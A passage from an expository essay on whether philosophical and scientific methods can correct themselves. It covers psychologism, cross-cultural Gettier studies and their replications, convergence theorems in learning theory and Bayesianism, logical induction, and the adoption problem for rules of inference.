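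Critics exposed the fault using logic and examples that both sides accepted. The positivists could not dismiss Church's argument, because they accepted its logic and wanted a criterion that counted scientific statements as meaningful and statements about the Absolute as meaningless. A series of failed definitions does not prove that no definition will work, and Crispin Wright was still proposing a repair in 1989, in a paper subtitled "Another Puncture, Another Patch".

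### Logic and psychology

Many nineteenth-century philosophers thought that logic describes how people think, a view its opponents called psychologism. Mill called logic a branch of psychology. He thought we learn the law of non-contradiction from experience, by noticing that belief and disbelief exclude each other.

The German logician Gottlob Frege attacked this view in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) and again in 1893, when he imagined meeting beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. A follower of psychologism could only record that they think one way and we think another. Frege said he would call their thinking a previously unknown kind of madness, because it would still make sense to ask who was right. He held that the laws of logic are laws of truth. In his view, people should follow them if they want to reach the truth, however they actually think.

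Edmund Husserl relied heavily on psychology in his first book, on arithmetic, which Frege reviewed harshly in 1894. In his *Logical Investigations* (1900) he turned against psychologism. He argued that psychological laws are rough generalisations from experience, so if logic rested on them, a contradiction would only probably be false. He added that the laws of mechanics explain why a calculating machine shows a certain figure, but not why that figure is the correct sum.

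Frege and Husserl exposed this fault without an experiment, by pointing out a distinction that their opponents already used whenever they called somebody's reasoning mistaken. But it is less clear that their arguments decided the matter. In *Psychologism* (1995), the philosopher and historian Martin Kusch shows that Husserl failed to impress many contemporaries, and he stresses a fight over jobs. German universities had been giving chairs of philosophy to experimental psychologists, and in 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition against the practice.

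Psychology partly returned in 1969, when Quine proposed to treat the theory of knowledge as "a chapter of psychology". Carnap had hoped to reconstruct all talk of the physical world from sense experience and logic. Quine thought this hopeless and suggested studying how people actually get from sensory stimulation to theories. Jaegwon Kim objected in 1988, much as Frege might have, that an account of what causes a belief leaves out whether anything justifies it. Quine's answer was that the normative part of the subject is a kind of engineering, which finds effective means to truth and prediction. (Laudan treated rules of method in a similar way.)

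Quine and his successors wanted psychology to help choose methods that suit human minds. They did not revive the claim that valid reasoning is whatever people do, so Frege's distinction survived. But they still needed some way to judge the standards themselves. *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (Weinberg, Nichols and Stich, 2001) describes how Alvin Goldman handled this in 1986. Goldman wanted rules specifying which ways of forming beliefs are permissible, and a higher criterion for choosing between sets of rules. He tested that criterion by checking whether what it implied about particular cases matched people's intuitions.

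### Whose intuitions?

An intuition, in this sense, is a spontaneous judgement about a case, which the person may be unable to justify. The most famous examples involve cases Edmund Gettier described in 1963, in which people have a justified true belief but are right only by luck. Most philosophers judged that these people lack knowledge, and because of that judgement they gave up the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

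Weinberg and colleagues asked whether other people make the same judgement. They told students at Rutgers University about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of the 66 Western students, 49 (74%) said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car. Ten of 23 East Asian students (43%) and 9 of 23 students with roots in the Indian subcontinent (39%) agreed.

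Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued in "Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions" (2001) that reflective equilibrium and similar methods take in intuitions and produce norms. Groups with different intuitions may therefore get different norms, and no group has an obvious reason to prefer its own. Philip Kitcher suggested the objection that only the intuitions people have after long discussion matter. The three replied that nobody had shown that these intuitions would converge, and that a group's final view might depend on the order in which it met the examples. They called their results preliminary and said they wanted to shift the burden of proof.

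The car result did not replicate. In *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, Kim and Yuan gave Yale students the same story, and 85.4% of 82 East Asian students and 86.2% of 58 white students said that Bob only believes. Jennifer Nagel and Hamid Seyedsayamdost had already looked for the difference in separate studies and had not found it.

All these studies used English. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. They analysed 245 of 521 participants, excluding those who judged any character's belief unjustified. Given two options, most people in all four countries chose the philosophers' answer, that the character only feels as if he knows, over the answer that he knows.

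In the largest test in this series, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues questioned 2,230 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages. In their story, Paul's wife has not come home, and a hospital tells him that it has a patient with her name. The patient is a different woman, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. Asked whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital or only thought he knew, most people at 23 sites said that he only thought he knew. The exception was a group of about 20 Bedouins in Israel. When asked simply whether Paul knew, people gave much more mixed answers. At 13 sites the researchers could not distinguish the split from an even one, and at five, including those in France and Italy, most people said that he did know. The researchers note that people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel certain", which is why they added the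 more explicit question. That question may also have led people towards the philosophers' answer, so it's hard to say how common the intuition is.

Stephen Stich co-wrote both these studies and the 2001 report they undermine. The later work also gives Kitcher's objection some support. People with top marks on a short test of reflective thinking had two to three times the odds of giving the philosophers' answer, compared with people who scored zero. But the test measures a tendency to reflect, and nobody in the study had a long discussion.

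Experimental philosophers have checked their wider literature too. Twenty research teams in eight countries re-ran 40 studies from 2003 to 2015. By the teams' own judgement, 31 of the 40 results (77.5%) held up. The rate was 78.4% by statistical significance and 70.6% by a stricter comparison of effect sizes. In a similar psychology project, the rate was between 36% and 47%. Studies that changed the content of a story replicated most often, at about 90%, while only one of the four that compared groups of people replicated. An objector on Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* replies that so few group comparisons cannot support a general conclusion. Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* reviews a broader set of data from two decades and finds much less variation than the early studies suggested.

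Agreement removes one reason to distrust intuitions, but people everywhere can share a mistake. For example, nearly everyone who looks at a bright star with the naked eye sees the false rays that Galileo complained about. Weinberg and colleagues also asked why the norms produced by a method like reflective equilibrium should have any authority, a question that remains even if everyone's intuitions match.

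### Corrections or changes of fashion?

A method is corrected, rather than just going out of fashion, when people find a fault in it that its supporters can see too. Church's argument clearly led to a correction. Ayer himself told an interviewer in the 1970s that the main defect of logical positivism was that "nearly all of it was false", although he still approved of its general attitude. The failed replications were also a correction, perhaps the one most like a correction in science, because results from much larger groups replaced a result from 23 people.

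Fashion had more to do with philosophers' later return to metaphysics. Church showed that Ayer's criterion could not exclude metaphysics, but not that metaphysics was worth doing. Geerdink (2019), in *Progress in Philosophy*, credits its revival to modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and notes that this logic brought its own disputed assumptions about possible worlds. The defeat of psychologism was partly a correction and partly fashion. Frege and Husserl identified a real confusion, but an argument about the foundations of logic is a poor reason to keep psychologists out of philosophy departments.

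### What disagreement shows

If philosophers correct their methods, one might expect them to agree more over time. In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers at 99 leading departments for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, and 931 replied. About 82% accepted that there is an external world we can know about. But 59% thought free will is compatible with determinism, 14% thought it is incompatible and that we have it, and 12% thought we have none. On what makes actions right, 26% favoured duties, 24% consequences and 18% virtues. A second survey in 2020, with 1,785 respondents from a wider group, again found deep divisions on most central questions.

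Pessimists argue from such figures that philosophical methods are unreliable. Whichever of the three views about right action is correct, no more than 26% of the philosophers in 2009 held it. If all three are wrong, at most the third or so who gave some other answer were right. The people who disagree have read the same books and know each other's arguments, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to ignorance. Peter van Inwagen said that he disagreed with David Lewis about free will, yet could not name any argument that Lewis had missed or any respect in which Lewis was the worse philosopher. Chalmers contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where people have come to agree on answers to many of the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900.

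Optimists reply that such surveys cover questions that are still open. They leave out whether Ayer's 1946 definition works, because philosophers agree that it doesn't. Daniel Stoljar argued in 2017 that philosophers have solved many problems and then moved on to new ones under the same names, so "the problem of free will" looks older than it is. On this view, philosophers reliably eliminate positions even when they can't tell which of the remaining ones is true.

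Geerdink doubts even that philosophy eliminates views. Laurence BonJour still defends the view that knowledge is justified true belief, half a century after Gettier, by requiring a justification so strong that it guarantees truth. And since a philosopher can usually repair a refuted view, the number of live positions need not shrink. The optimist is right that philosophers have eliminated exact formulations, such as Ayer's definition or the claim that an ordinary justified true belief is always knowledge, but the pessimist is right that broad outlooks usually survive. They survive, as Lewis put it, "at a price". BonJour can avoid Gettier's examples, but hardly any everyday belief has a justification that guarantees its truth, so he has to accept that people know much less than they think they do. Before 1963 few philosophers realised that keeping the old definition might require such a large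 concession.

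## Is a self-correcting method guaranteed to reach the truth?

People have corrected many standards of reasoning that they once trusted, but this does not show that self-correction leads to the truth. Peirce believed that in science it must lead there, given enough time. Since then, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proved theorems about when a method of learning is certain to reach the right answer. Each of these guarantees depends on assumptions about the question, the evidence or the learner.

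### From better theories to better estimates

Peirce imagined an ancient Greek who has seen enough tides to suspect that the tide will rise every half-day forever. The Greek makes more observations, finds that they fit, and provisionally accepts the idea. Peirce thought that the Greek could be justified only because his method, "persisted in, must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". Lin (2024) explains in *Convergence to the Truth* that the important word is "must". Peirce wanted a guarantee that holds in every situation compatible with what the Greek does not doubt, so that the Greek could work it out without already knowing how tides behave.

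The self-corrective thesis holds that scientific methods are justified because they correct their own errors. Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, argued that Peirce began with an ambitious version of the thesis and ended with a trivial one. In the ambitious version, scientists who keep using their methods will eventually expose a false theory, and they have a way to find one closer to the truth. Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce’s Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, quotes Laudan's verdict that Peirce found no general argument for this version. Peirce had an argument about estimating proportions, and then wrote as if it covered the rest of science.

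The argument about proportions is sound. Larger samples tend to give better estimates of what share of the balls in an urn are white. But counting more swans only gives a naturalist a better estimate of what share are white, and won't lead her to the idea that a gene controls the colour.

Bakalis defends Peirce by pointing out that Peirce never meant induction to work alone. When a test refutes a hypothesis, the inquirer guesses another, a step Peirce called abduction. It is still unclear why the guesses should ever include the right one. Peirce wrote that the only hope was that human ideas have some natural tendency to agree with the laws of nature. Bakalis defends the correction of errors but gives up Peirce's account of convergence on the truth, which Bakalis considers problematic.

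### Testing for particular errors

Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, replies that the critics have misunderstood what Peirce meant by the long run. Suppose a man weighs himself on ten well-calibrated scales before and after a holiday, and none shows a gain. He should believe the result because ten good scales would very probably have shown a gain if there had been one, not because using more scales would bring the average closer to his true weight. The "long run" refers to how often a procedure would mislead people if they repeated it with the same sample size, and they can use that rate to judge how far to trust the result they already have.

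Mayo calls a test severe if the data fit the hypothesis and the test would very probably have exposed an error if the hypothesis were false. In her example of a test that is not severe, researchers compare treated and untreated women on 20 measures, such as memory, and report only the one on which the treatment seems to help. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 comparisons is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The researchers would probably have found something to report even if the treatment did nothing.

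Peirce also claimed that induction corrects its own premises. In his example, an investigator using a census to work out how long people live notices that far more men give their age as 21 than as 20, even though people usually prefer round numbers. The likely explanation is that some younger men say they are 21. The investigator can estimate how many did so and correct the figures, which, as Mayo observes, makes the data more accurate than the original reports. This investigator can keep the false reports and learn from the pattern of their errors, whereas Neurath's scholar Kalon had to throw out one of his conflicting reports.

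Peirce thought he needed roughly random samples, but not the assumption that nature is uniform. He thought investigators could usually discover when a sample was not random enough, for instance by choosing a second sample in a different way. Mayo adds that scales that give the right answer for known weights should also work for unknown ones, unless some malign power is interfering. Peirce admitted assuming that there was no such power.

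This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, at least for experimental science. It gives less support to the ambitious thesis, because a severe test can show that a theory has a particular fault without showing what to believe instead. Severe testing also requires some idea of how often the test would miss the fault. Physicians can often estimate this for a clinical trial, but nobody knows how often philosophers fail to think of a counterexample to a false definition.

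### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, accepted David Hume's argument that we cannot prove that observed patterns will continue. He thought people should extrapolate anyway because they have nothing to lose by it. Under his "straight rule", an inquirer who has seen *m* white balls in *n* draws estimates that the long-run proportion of white balls is *m*/*n*.

Suppose the proportion of white balls drawn has a limit of 0.6. By the definition of a limit, the observed proportion must eventually stay within 0.01 of 0.6, and later within 0.001. The straight rule's estimates are the observed proportions, so they must converge on 0.6 too. Now suppose there is no limit. For example, the draws might give one white ball, then two black, four white, eight black and so on, so that the proportion of white swings between about a third and two-thirds forever. The straight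 rule fails here, but so does every other rule, because there is no limit to find.

But infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. For any fixed number *c*, a rule can estimate the limit as *m*/*n* + *c*/*n*. The extra term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so this rule converges to the limit whenever Reichenbach's does. The table shows what three such rules give for the same draws.

| Draws | White balls | Straight rule (*c* = 0) | *c* = 2 | *c* = −5 |
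|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 58 | 0.580 | 0.600 | 0.530 |
| 1,000 | 603 | 0.603 | 0.605 | 0.598 |

The rules give different estimates for every finite sample, which is the only kind people ever have. Worse, someone can get any estimate they like after ten draws by choosing the right value of *c*. We can exclude some of these rules on other grounds. For example, adding 2/*n* to the estimates for both white and black makes the two proportions add up to more than 1. But adding 2/*n* for white and subtracting it for black avoids this problem.

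Reichenbach knew about the rival rules and preferred his own because it was the simplest. But a guarantee that concerns only the long run does not, by itself, determine what anyone should believe now. According to Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* (2001), Wesley Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's argument needs extra norms of rationality to constrain what people infer now. Carnap had made a similar complaint in 1945.

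### When will the ornithologist stop changing her mind?

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam, a student of Reichenbach's, and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold began what is now formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which questions an inquirer can reliably answer from a stream of observations. Its central idea is convergence in the limit, which means that an inquirer reaches the truth after finitely many changes of mind and stays there, perhaps without knowing she has reached it.

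The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this with an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. She examines ravens one at a time, and we assume that if there is a raven of another colour, she will eventually see one. Suppose she conjectures that all ravens are black as soon as she has seen one black raven. If she is wrong, she will eventually see a raven of another colour and change her mind, so she converges to the truth with at most one retraction whether or not all ravens are black.

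A sceptical colleague never goes beyond the evidence. If a white raven turns up, he concludes that not all ravens are black. But if every raven is black, he never decides whether they all are, so he does not converge on the correct answer. This objection does not assume that nature is uniform, and the bold ornithologist can agree with him that the next raven might be white.

A contrary colleague sees only black ravens and concludes that there must be one of another colour. If he keeps seeing only black ravens, he must eventually abandon this conclusion, or he will never be right in the case where all ravens are black. But a white raven may then appear, and he has to change his mind again. He therefore risks at least two retractions, compared with one for the bold ornithologist, and the first may replace a true belief with a false one.

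If all ravens are black, the bold ornithologist never knows that she has finished. However many black ravens she has seen, the next one may be white. William James said that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. She could know that her inquiry was over only if she found a white raven.

Counting retractions gives a partial answer to Carnap. Lin adds a stability requirement, which is that an inquirer who has reached the truth must never give it up. He proves that in the raven problem, an inquirer who meets this requirement and also converges to the truth can never predict against the evidence, not even after the first bird. The answer does not extend directly to Reichenbach's urn, where chance can always produce a misleading run of draws. No rule can meet Lin's standard for the ravens there, so statisticians settle for a high probability of getting close to the truth. Rules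 with different values of *c* can all meet that lower standard.

The rule that worked for ravens, keeping a hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it, can lead to lock-in on harder questions. Suppose we know that either all swans are white or all are black, apart from a finite number of exceptions, and we want to know which. No finite set of observations contradicts either hypothesis. Someone who follows the rule and starts with "nearly all are white" can see a million black swans in a row and call each one an exception. A better rule is to switch whenever more than, say, 70% of the swans seen so far are of the other colour. This rule converges on the truth because the exceptions eventually run out.

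Learning theorists have proved exactly which questions an inquirer can answer in the limit. Each possible answer must be equivalent to a list of more specific claims, any of which observation would eventually refute if it were false. "Nearly all swans are white" meets this condition, because it amounts to "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most three", and so on. Without the assumption that the swans will eventually all be one colour, no method is certain to find out whether black swans will keep appearing forever. A malicious supplier could send black swans until the inquirer says that they will never stop, then white ones until she says that the black ones have stopped, and then black ones again. She never settles on an answer, because she has to change her mind each time or risk being wrong for good.

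### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam also found a limit on what any single mechanical method can learn. In 1963 he used it to argue against Carnap, who hoped to write down a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. A simplified version of the argument uses only a sequence of 0s and 1s and a learner that follows a program to predict the next digit.

For any such learner, we can build a sequence that it always predicts wrongly by making each digit the opposite of the learner's prediction. The sequence is still regular, in the sense that a program can generate it by running the learner's program and flipping each answer. So for every computable learner, there is a computable regularity that it never learns.

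For example, suppose a learner predicts 1 if it has seen more 1s than 0s, and otherwise predicts 0. We build a sequence by always writing the opposite of its prediction. It starts by predicting 0, so we write 1. Now it has seen more 1s and predicts 1, so we write 0. The counts are equal again, so the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence simply alternates between 1 and 0, but the learner gets every term wrong. We can easily build a better learner that recognises alternation, but the same construction will produce a different sequence that defeats it.

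A learner could wait forever for a prediction if it goes through a list of every program that generates a sequence and uses the first that fits the data so far. Some programs run forever without producing their next digit, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow.

Putnam thought scientists do better than Carnap's formula could, because they can take up hypotheses as people propose them. If they keep each hypothesis until it fails and then move on to the next, they will eventually settle on the right one, provided somebody proposes it. Their success therefore depends on where good guesses come from, which was Peirce's problem. If a program produces all the proposals, the program and the scientists' rule together form one computable learner, and Putnam's argument applies to it as well.

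### Bayesian learners and the cost of a zero

Bayesians replace conjectures with degrees of belief. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose an urn contains either 60% or 40% white balls. The true figure is 60%, but she gives it a prior probability of only 1%. Every white ball she draws multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every black ball divides them by 1.5. After 60 white and 40 black balls, she has multiplied her initial odds of 1 to 99 by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. The odds are now about 34 to 1, a probability of 97%.

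A second Bayesian who started at 99% would end up very near her. Bayesian convergence theorems are attractive because they show that, under suitable conditions, people with very different priors come to agree on the truth. But a third Bayesian who started at exactly zero will stay there, because zero multiplied by 3,325 is still zero. Leaving a hypothesis out has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. If the urn contains 90% white balls and the first Bayesian has considered only 60% and 40%, she will become almost certain that the answer is 60%.

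Putnam's argument shows that no computable prior can give some probability to every possibility, even if the only possibilities are computable sequences. We can build a computable sequence by choosing, at each step, a next digit that a Bayesian with that prior does not strongly expect. The probability she gives to the whole sequence then shrinks to zero. Ray Solomonoff defined a prior that gives every computable sequence some weight, but no program can calculate it.

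In 1963 the statistician David Freedman showed that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, some priors lead to confidence in a falsehood even though they don't exclude the truth. By a well-known theorem of Joseph Doob's, a Bayesian should be certain that she will converge to the truth, but this certainty is calculated from her own prior, so a person with a badly mistaken prior can be just as certain. Lin describes a more useful response, which starts from Freedman's work and requires a prior to converge to the truth under the assumptions of the problem before anybody relies on it. In some problems this requirement leads to a preference for simple hypotheses.

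### A market in mathematical sentences

Ordinary Bayesian theory can't guide someone who is still working out what an argument implies, because an ideal Bayesian gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, proposed a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

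Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so its price acts as a probability. Each day, a separate program proves more theorems from a fixed set of axioms. The traders are programs that use past and present prices to decide what to buy and sell, and they must run reasonably quickly. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

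Suppose the market sells a sentence for 40 cents and its negation for 40 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar. If the market made such mistakes forever, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making them. The same reasoning applies to any pattern that a quick program can detect.

Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that sets such prices. It gradually adds more of the possible traders, limits what each can lose, and looks each day for prices at which their combined trades cannot make a significant profit. The researchers proved that the price of every sentence converges, that provable sentences end up at 1 and disprovable ones at 0, and that the final prices are consistent with one another. Also, if a quick program prints a new theorem every day, the market eventually prices each one near 1 when it appears,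 even if its proof will take far longer to find.

Putnam's argument does not defeat the market, because the market has to beat only quick traders and can run much more slowly than any of them. The drawback is that the guarantees include no useful limit on how long a price will take to settle. Nobody can calculate this time in general, because that would let us separate provable sentences from disprovable ones, which logicians have shown to be impossible.

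The market does revise its methods, in a sense. Each trader embodies a way of spotting errors, and a trader that keeps losing uses up its budget and stops affecting prices. But the market cannot revise the criterion by which traders succeed, or the axioms that determine which sentences pay. Although its prices can accurately forecast its own future prices, trading cannot show that being hard to exploit is the wrong aim, or that one of the axioms is false. The market also leaves unsettled any question that the axioms leave open. If it uses the standard axioms of arithmetic and they are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed, and the price of "these axioms are consistent" settles strictly between 0 and 1.

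### Changing the method, or running out of data

Peirce's guarantee was for a method "persisted in", and the later theorems also concern a method fixed in advance and kept. They do not extend to an inquirer who changes methods, even if every method she adopts is a good one. Suppose that after *n* draws she estimates the proportion of white balls by adding *c*/*n* to the observed proportion, but raises *c* from 2 at ten draws to 20 at a hundred and 200 at a thousand. With the draws in the table, she would get 0.9, 0.78 and 0.803. Each rule would have led her to the truth if she had kept to it, but because she keeps switching, her estimate stays 0.2 above the observed proportion and does not converge on the true one.

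She could avoid this by adopting a fixed rule about when to change methods. The rule and the methods then form one larger method, and if we can prove that it converges, she has her guarantee back. (Theorists have proved convergence results of this kind for language models that reward their own outputs, again under assumptions fixed in advance.) But she then never revises the rule itself, and if she can follow it mechanically, Putnam's argument also applies to the larger method. Somebody must also choose what to require of that method. Lin proposes that a justified method must achieve the highest kind of convergence possible for the problem, and acknowledges that we must still specify the correct ranking of kinds.

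Some questions stay open no matter how long inquiry continues. The ornithologist could rely on eventually seeing a white raven if there was one. In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2022) drops that assumption and considers a demon that always hides a white raven behind the ornithologist. She sees only black ravens whether or not the demon exists, so no method can find the truth in both cases. Lin looks for a weaker ideal that would still favour concluding that all ravens are black, but the ornithologist could meet that ideal and still not know whether a white raven is hidden.

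Bayesian updating does not help here. If one ornithologist starts out thinking it nine times as likely that all ravens are black as that a demon is hiding a white one, and another thinks the reverse, seeing a million black ravens will not change either one's odds. Philosophers who disagree about what makes actions right are in a similar position if no observation bears on their dispute. They can still change each other's minds with arguments, but to prove that this would lead them to the truth, we would first have to say how much each kind of argument should count, and philosophers disagree about that too.

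## Can the most basic rules of inference be revised?

When the ornithologist sees a white raven, she concludes that not all ravens are black. Every method of learning relies on steps like this, in which someone draws a conclusion from what they already accept. A sailor on Neurath's ship can replace one plank while standing on another. But if every revision depends on the same few rules of inference, it is hard to see how anyone could revise those rules without relying on them.

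### The Tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll made a joke of this difficulty in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise asks Achilles to consider three sentences:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but does not yet accept the conclusion, Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has him write this down as C, but still does not accept Z. Achilles therefore adds D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and then E, which says the same with D included. Months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects "several millions more".

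D states, for this one case, the rule that logicians call modus ponens: from "if P then Q" and P, infer Q. The Tortoise accepts D, but only as another premise. Adding premises does not help someone who does not draw conclusions from them.

In 1936 Quine used the same regress against the view that logic is true by convention. As Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) explain in *How to Adopt a Logic*, a convention such as "every statement of the form 'if P then P' is true" covers infinitely many statements, and people need logic to derive any particular one from it. They must therefore be able to reason before they can follow the convention.

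### Kripke's raven

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this argument against Quine himself in lectures in 1974, and published it in *The Question of Logic* (Kripke 2024). His example involves universal instantiation, the rule that takes us from "all Fs are G" to "this F is G".

Imagine a man, Harry, who does not infer instances from universal statements. In Fairbank and Hlobil's (2025) version of the example, from *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, Harry believes that all ravens are black, and we show him a closed box with a raven inside. He does not know what colour the raven is. We tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He trusts us and believes this, but when we ask about the raven again, he still does not know its colour.

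Harry has failed to adopt the rule. Romina Birman, then publishing as Romina Padró, named this the adoption problem in 2015. *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (Birman 2023) divides adoption into accepting a statement of a rule and then, because of that, coming to infer by it. If Harry already infers by the rule, he has nothing to adopt. If he does not, accepting a statement of it will not help him, because he would need the rule to apply the statement. The table sets out the two inferences he would have to make.

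| | About the raven | About the rule |
|---|---|---|
| General premise | All ravens are black | All universal statements imply their instances |
| Particular premise | This is a raven | "All ravens are black" is a universal statement |
| Conclusion | This is black | "All ravens are black" implies its instances |

Both inferences go from a claim about all cases to a claim about one. Harry must draw the conclusion about the rule before the new principle can help him with the raven, but drawing it takes the kind of step he cannot make. Modus ponens raises the same difficulty. A statement of it has the form "if you have premises like these, you may infer this", and a person needs modus ponens to get from that statement to the inference.

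Harry might suddenly see the connection when he hears the principle, and the argument doesn't rule this out. Fairbank and Hlobil report that defenders of the argument would then ask how this differs from his seeing it after taking a pill or being hit on the head. The defenders want to know how he could rationally acquire the new habit by accepting the principle.

### Quine's claim and Putnam's proposal

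Quine wrote in 1951 that "no statement is immune to revision", and he included the laws of logic. One of his examples was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, "either P or not P".

In 1968 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed giving up the distributive law for quantum events. This law takes us from "P, and either Q or R" to "either P and Q, or P and R". The two-slit experiment shows why someone might doubt it. Physicists fire particles one at a time at a barrier with two slits and record where they land on a screen behind it. Suppose a particle landed at a certain spot, and it went through either the left slit or the right slit. By the distributive law, either it landed there and went through the left slit, or it landed there and went through the right. We would then expect the number of particles at that spot to equal the number that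 arrive when only the left slit is open plus the number that arrive when only the right one is. In fact, some spots receive fewer particles with both slits open than with one. The usual response is to deny that each particle went through one particular slit. Putnam wanted to keep that assumption and reject the distributive law instead, though he later abandoned the idea.

Kripke objected that nobody can treat logic as a hypothesis, because people need logic to work out what a hypothesis implies. He could not see how Quine escaped the difficulty Quine himself had raised for the conventionalists.

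Fairbank and Hlobil identify three assumptions in the argument about Harry:

- A person adopts a rule rationally only if they could not infer by it before, and can now do so in virtue of accepting it.
- To get that far, they must first reason from the statement of the rule and then apply the result to the case in front of them.
- For some rules, reasoning from the statement already requires the rule itself.

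Anyone who thinks people can rationally adopt every rule of logic has to reject at least one of these. Philosophers have tried rejecting each of them.

### Dropping rules and adding them

Harry is trying to gain a rule he lacks. Cohnitz and Nicolai observe that in most real disputes about logic, reformers instead want people to stop using a rule they already have. Intuitionists, for instance, give up excluded middle because they think a mathematical statement is true only if somebody could in principle prove it. A person can drop a rule without adopting a new one. Putnam's proposal is also of this kind, since he wanted to restrict the distributive law and had no new rule to teach.

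Cohnitz and Nicolai also describe how someone could add a rule. For example, an intuitionist could decide to accept double negation elimination, which lets us infer P from "not not P".

1. She accepts the general principle "if not not P, then P".
2. She has already proved that it is not the case that a certain equation has no solution.
3. She puts "the equation has a solution" in place of P. This gives her "if it is not the case that the equation has no solution, then it has a solution".
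4. By modus ponens, she concludes that the equation has a solution.

To apply double negation elimination, she needed modus ponens and the ability to substitute a sentence for a letter, but not double negation elimination itself. Cohnitz and Nicolai think that anyone who speaks a language can make such substitutions, because a person who understands "Sam kisses Martin" can also understand "Martin kisses Sam". Substitution is much narrower than universal instantiation, since it applies only to expressions of a language, whereas universal instantiation also applies to things such as ravens.

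This is a convincing defence of the revisions that logicians actually argue about. The regress about Harry does not count against Putnam's proposal, though the proposal may still fail for other reasons. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, doubt that we have any clear idea of an "or" that does not obey the distributive law, so it is uncertain what "the left slit or the right slit" would mean under Putnam's proposal.

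Cohnitz and Nicolai concede that someone with no logic at all could not adopt modus ponens by being told about it. But they add that Quine never needed to say otherwise, because the first reasoners could have picked up the habit of using the rule long before anyone described it. This explains how logic could have begun, but it does not show that people who now use modus ponens could have good reason to stop.

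### Learning to infer from a coach

Devitt and Roberts (2023) argue in *Changing Our Logic* that even Harry can adopt universal instantiation, because inferring is a skill. Psychologists distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and people usually need practice to get from the first to the second. A jumper learns the Fosbury Flop, the backwards high jump, by following a description of it until the movements become automatic, not just by believing the description.

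Devitt originally proposed that Harry could train himself in the same way, by repeatedly telling himself to infer an instance from something he believes about all Fs, but Roberts convinced him that this does not work. Harry must learn to make the inference when it is useful, not to produce facts about random ravens. His instruction therefore has to be something like "whenever you believe that all Fs are G, and you want to know about a particular F, infer that it is G". This instruction is general and conditional, so to follow it he needs something very close to universal instantiation and modus ponens.

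A coach can get around this. Suppose Harry believes that all the animals in a film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film, and he wants to know about Alex. The coach tells him, "infer that Alex talks". After many such examples, Harry starts to make these inferences unprompted. Devitt and Roberts consider the change rational because Harry accepted the principle and hired the coach for that reason. Much of the training is not reasoning, but they say the same of learning any skill.

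Birman rules out training by definition, since she requires that Harry's acceptance of the principle be his sole reason and explanation for inferring as he now does. Devitt and Roberts reply, fairly, that nobody could learn any skill from a description under that condition. Still, their account relies heavily on their coach, who chooses the occasions for each inference. Harry could not do this for himself, and the coach must already have the skill to do it. A community where nobody inferred from "all" to "this one" would have no such coach. Devitt and Roberts suppose that our ancestors acquired the rule through evolution and unreflective learning, and they doubt that a creature able to understand the principle could lack the habit.

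### A witness against itself

Boghossian and Wright also doubt the original argument about Harry, though they end up close to Kripke. They question the assumption that a person always follows a rule by inferring from its statement what to do. If each inference needed another inference to license it, nobody could finish one. People also seem to follow policies more directly. For example, a woman who decides to answer every email as soon as it arrives can do so without deducing each time that she should.

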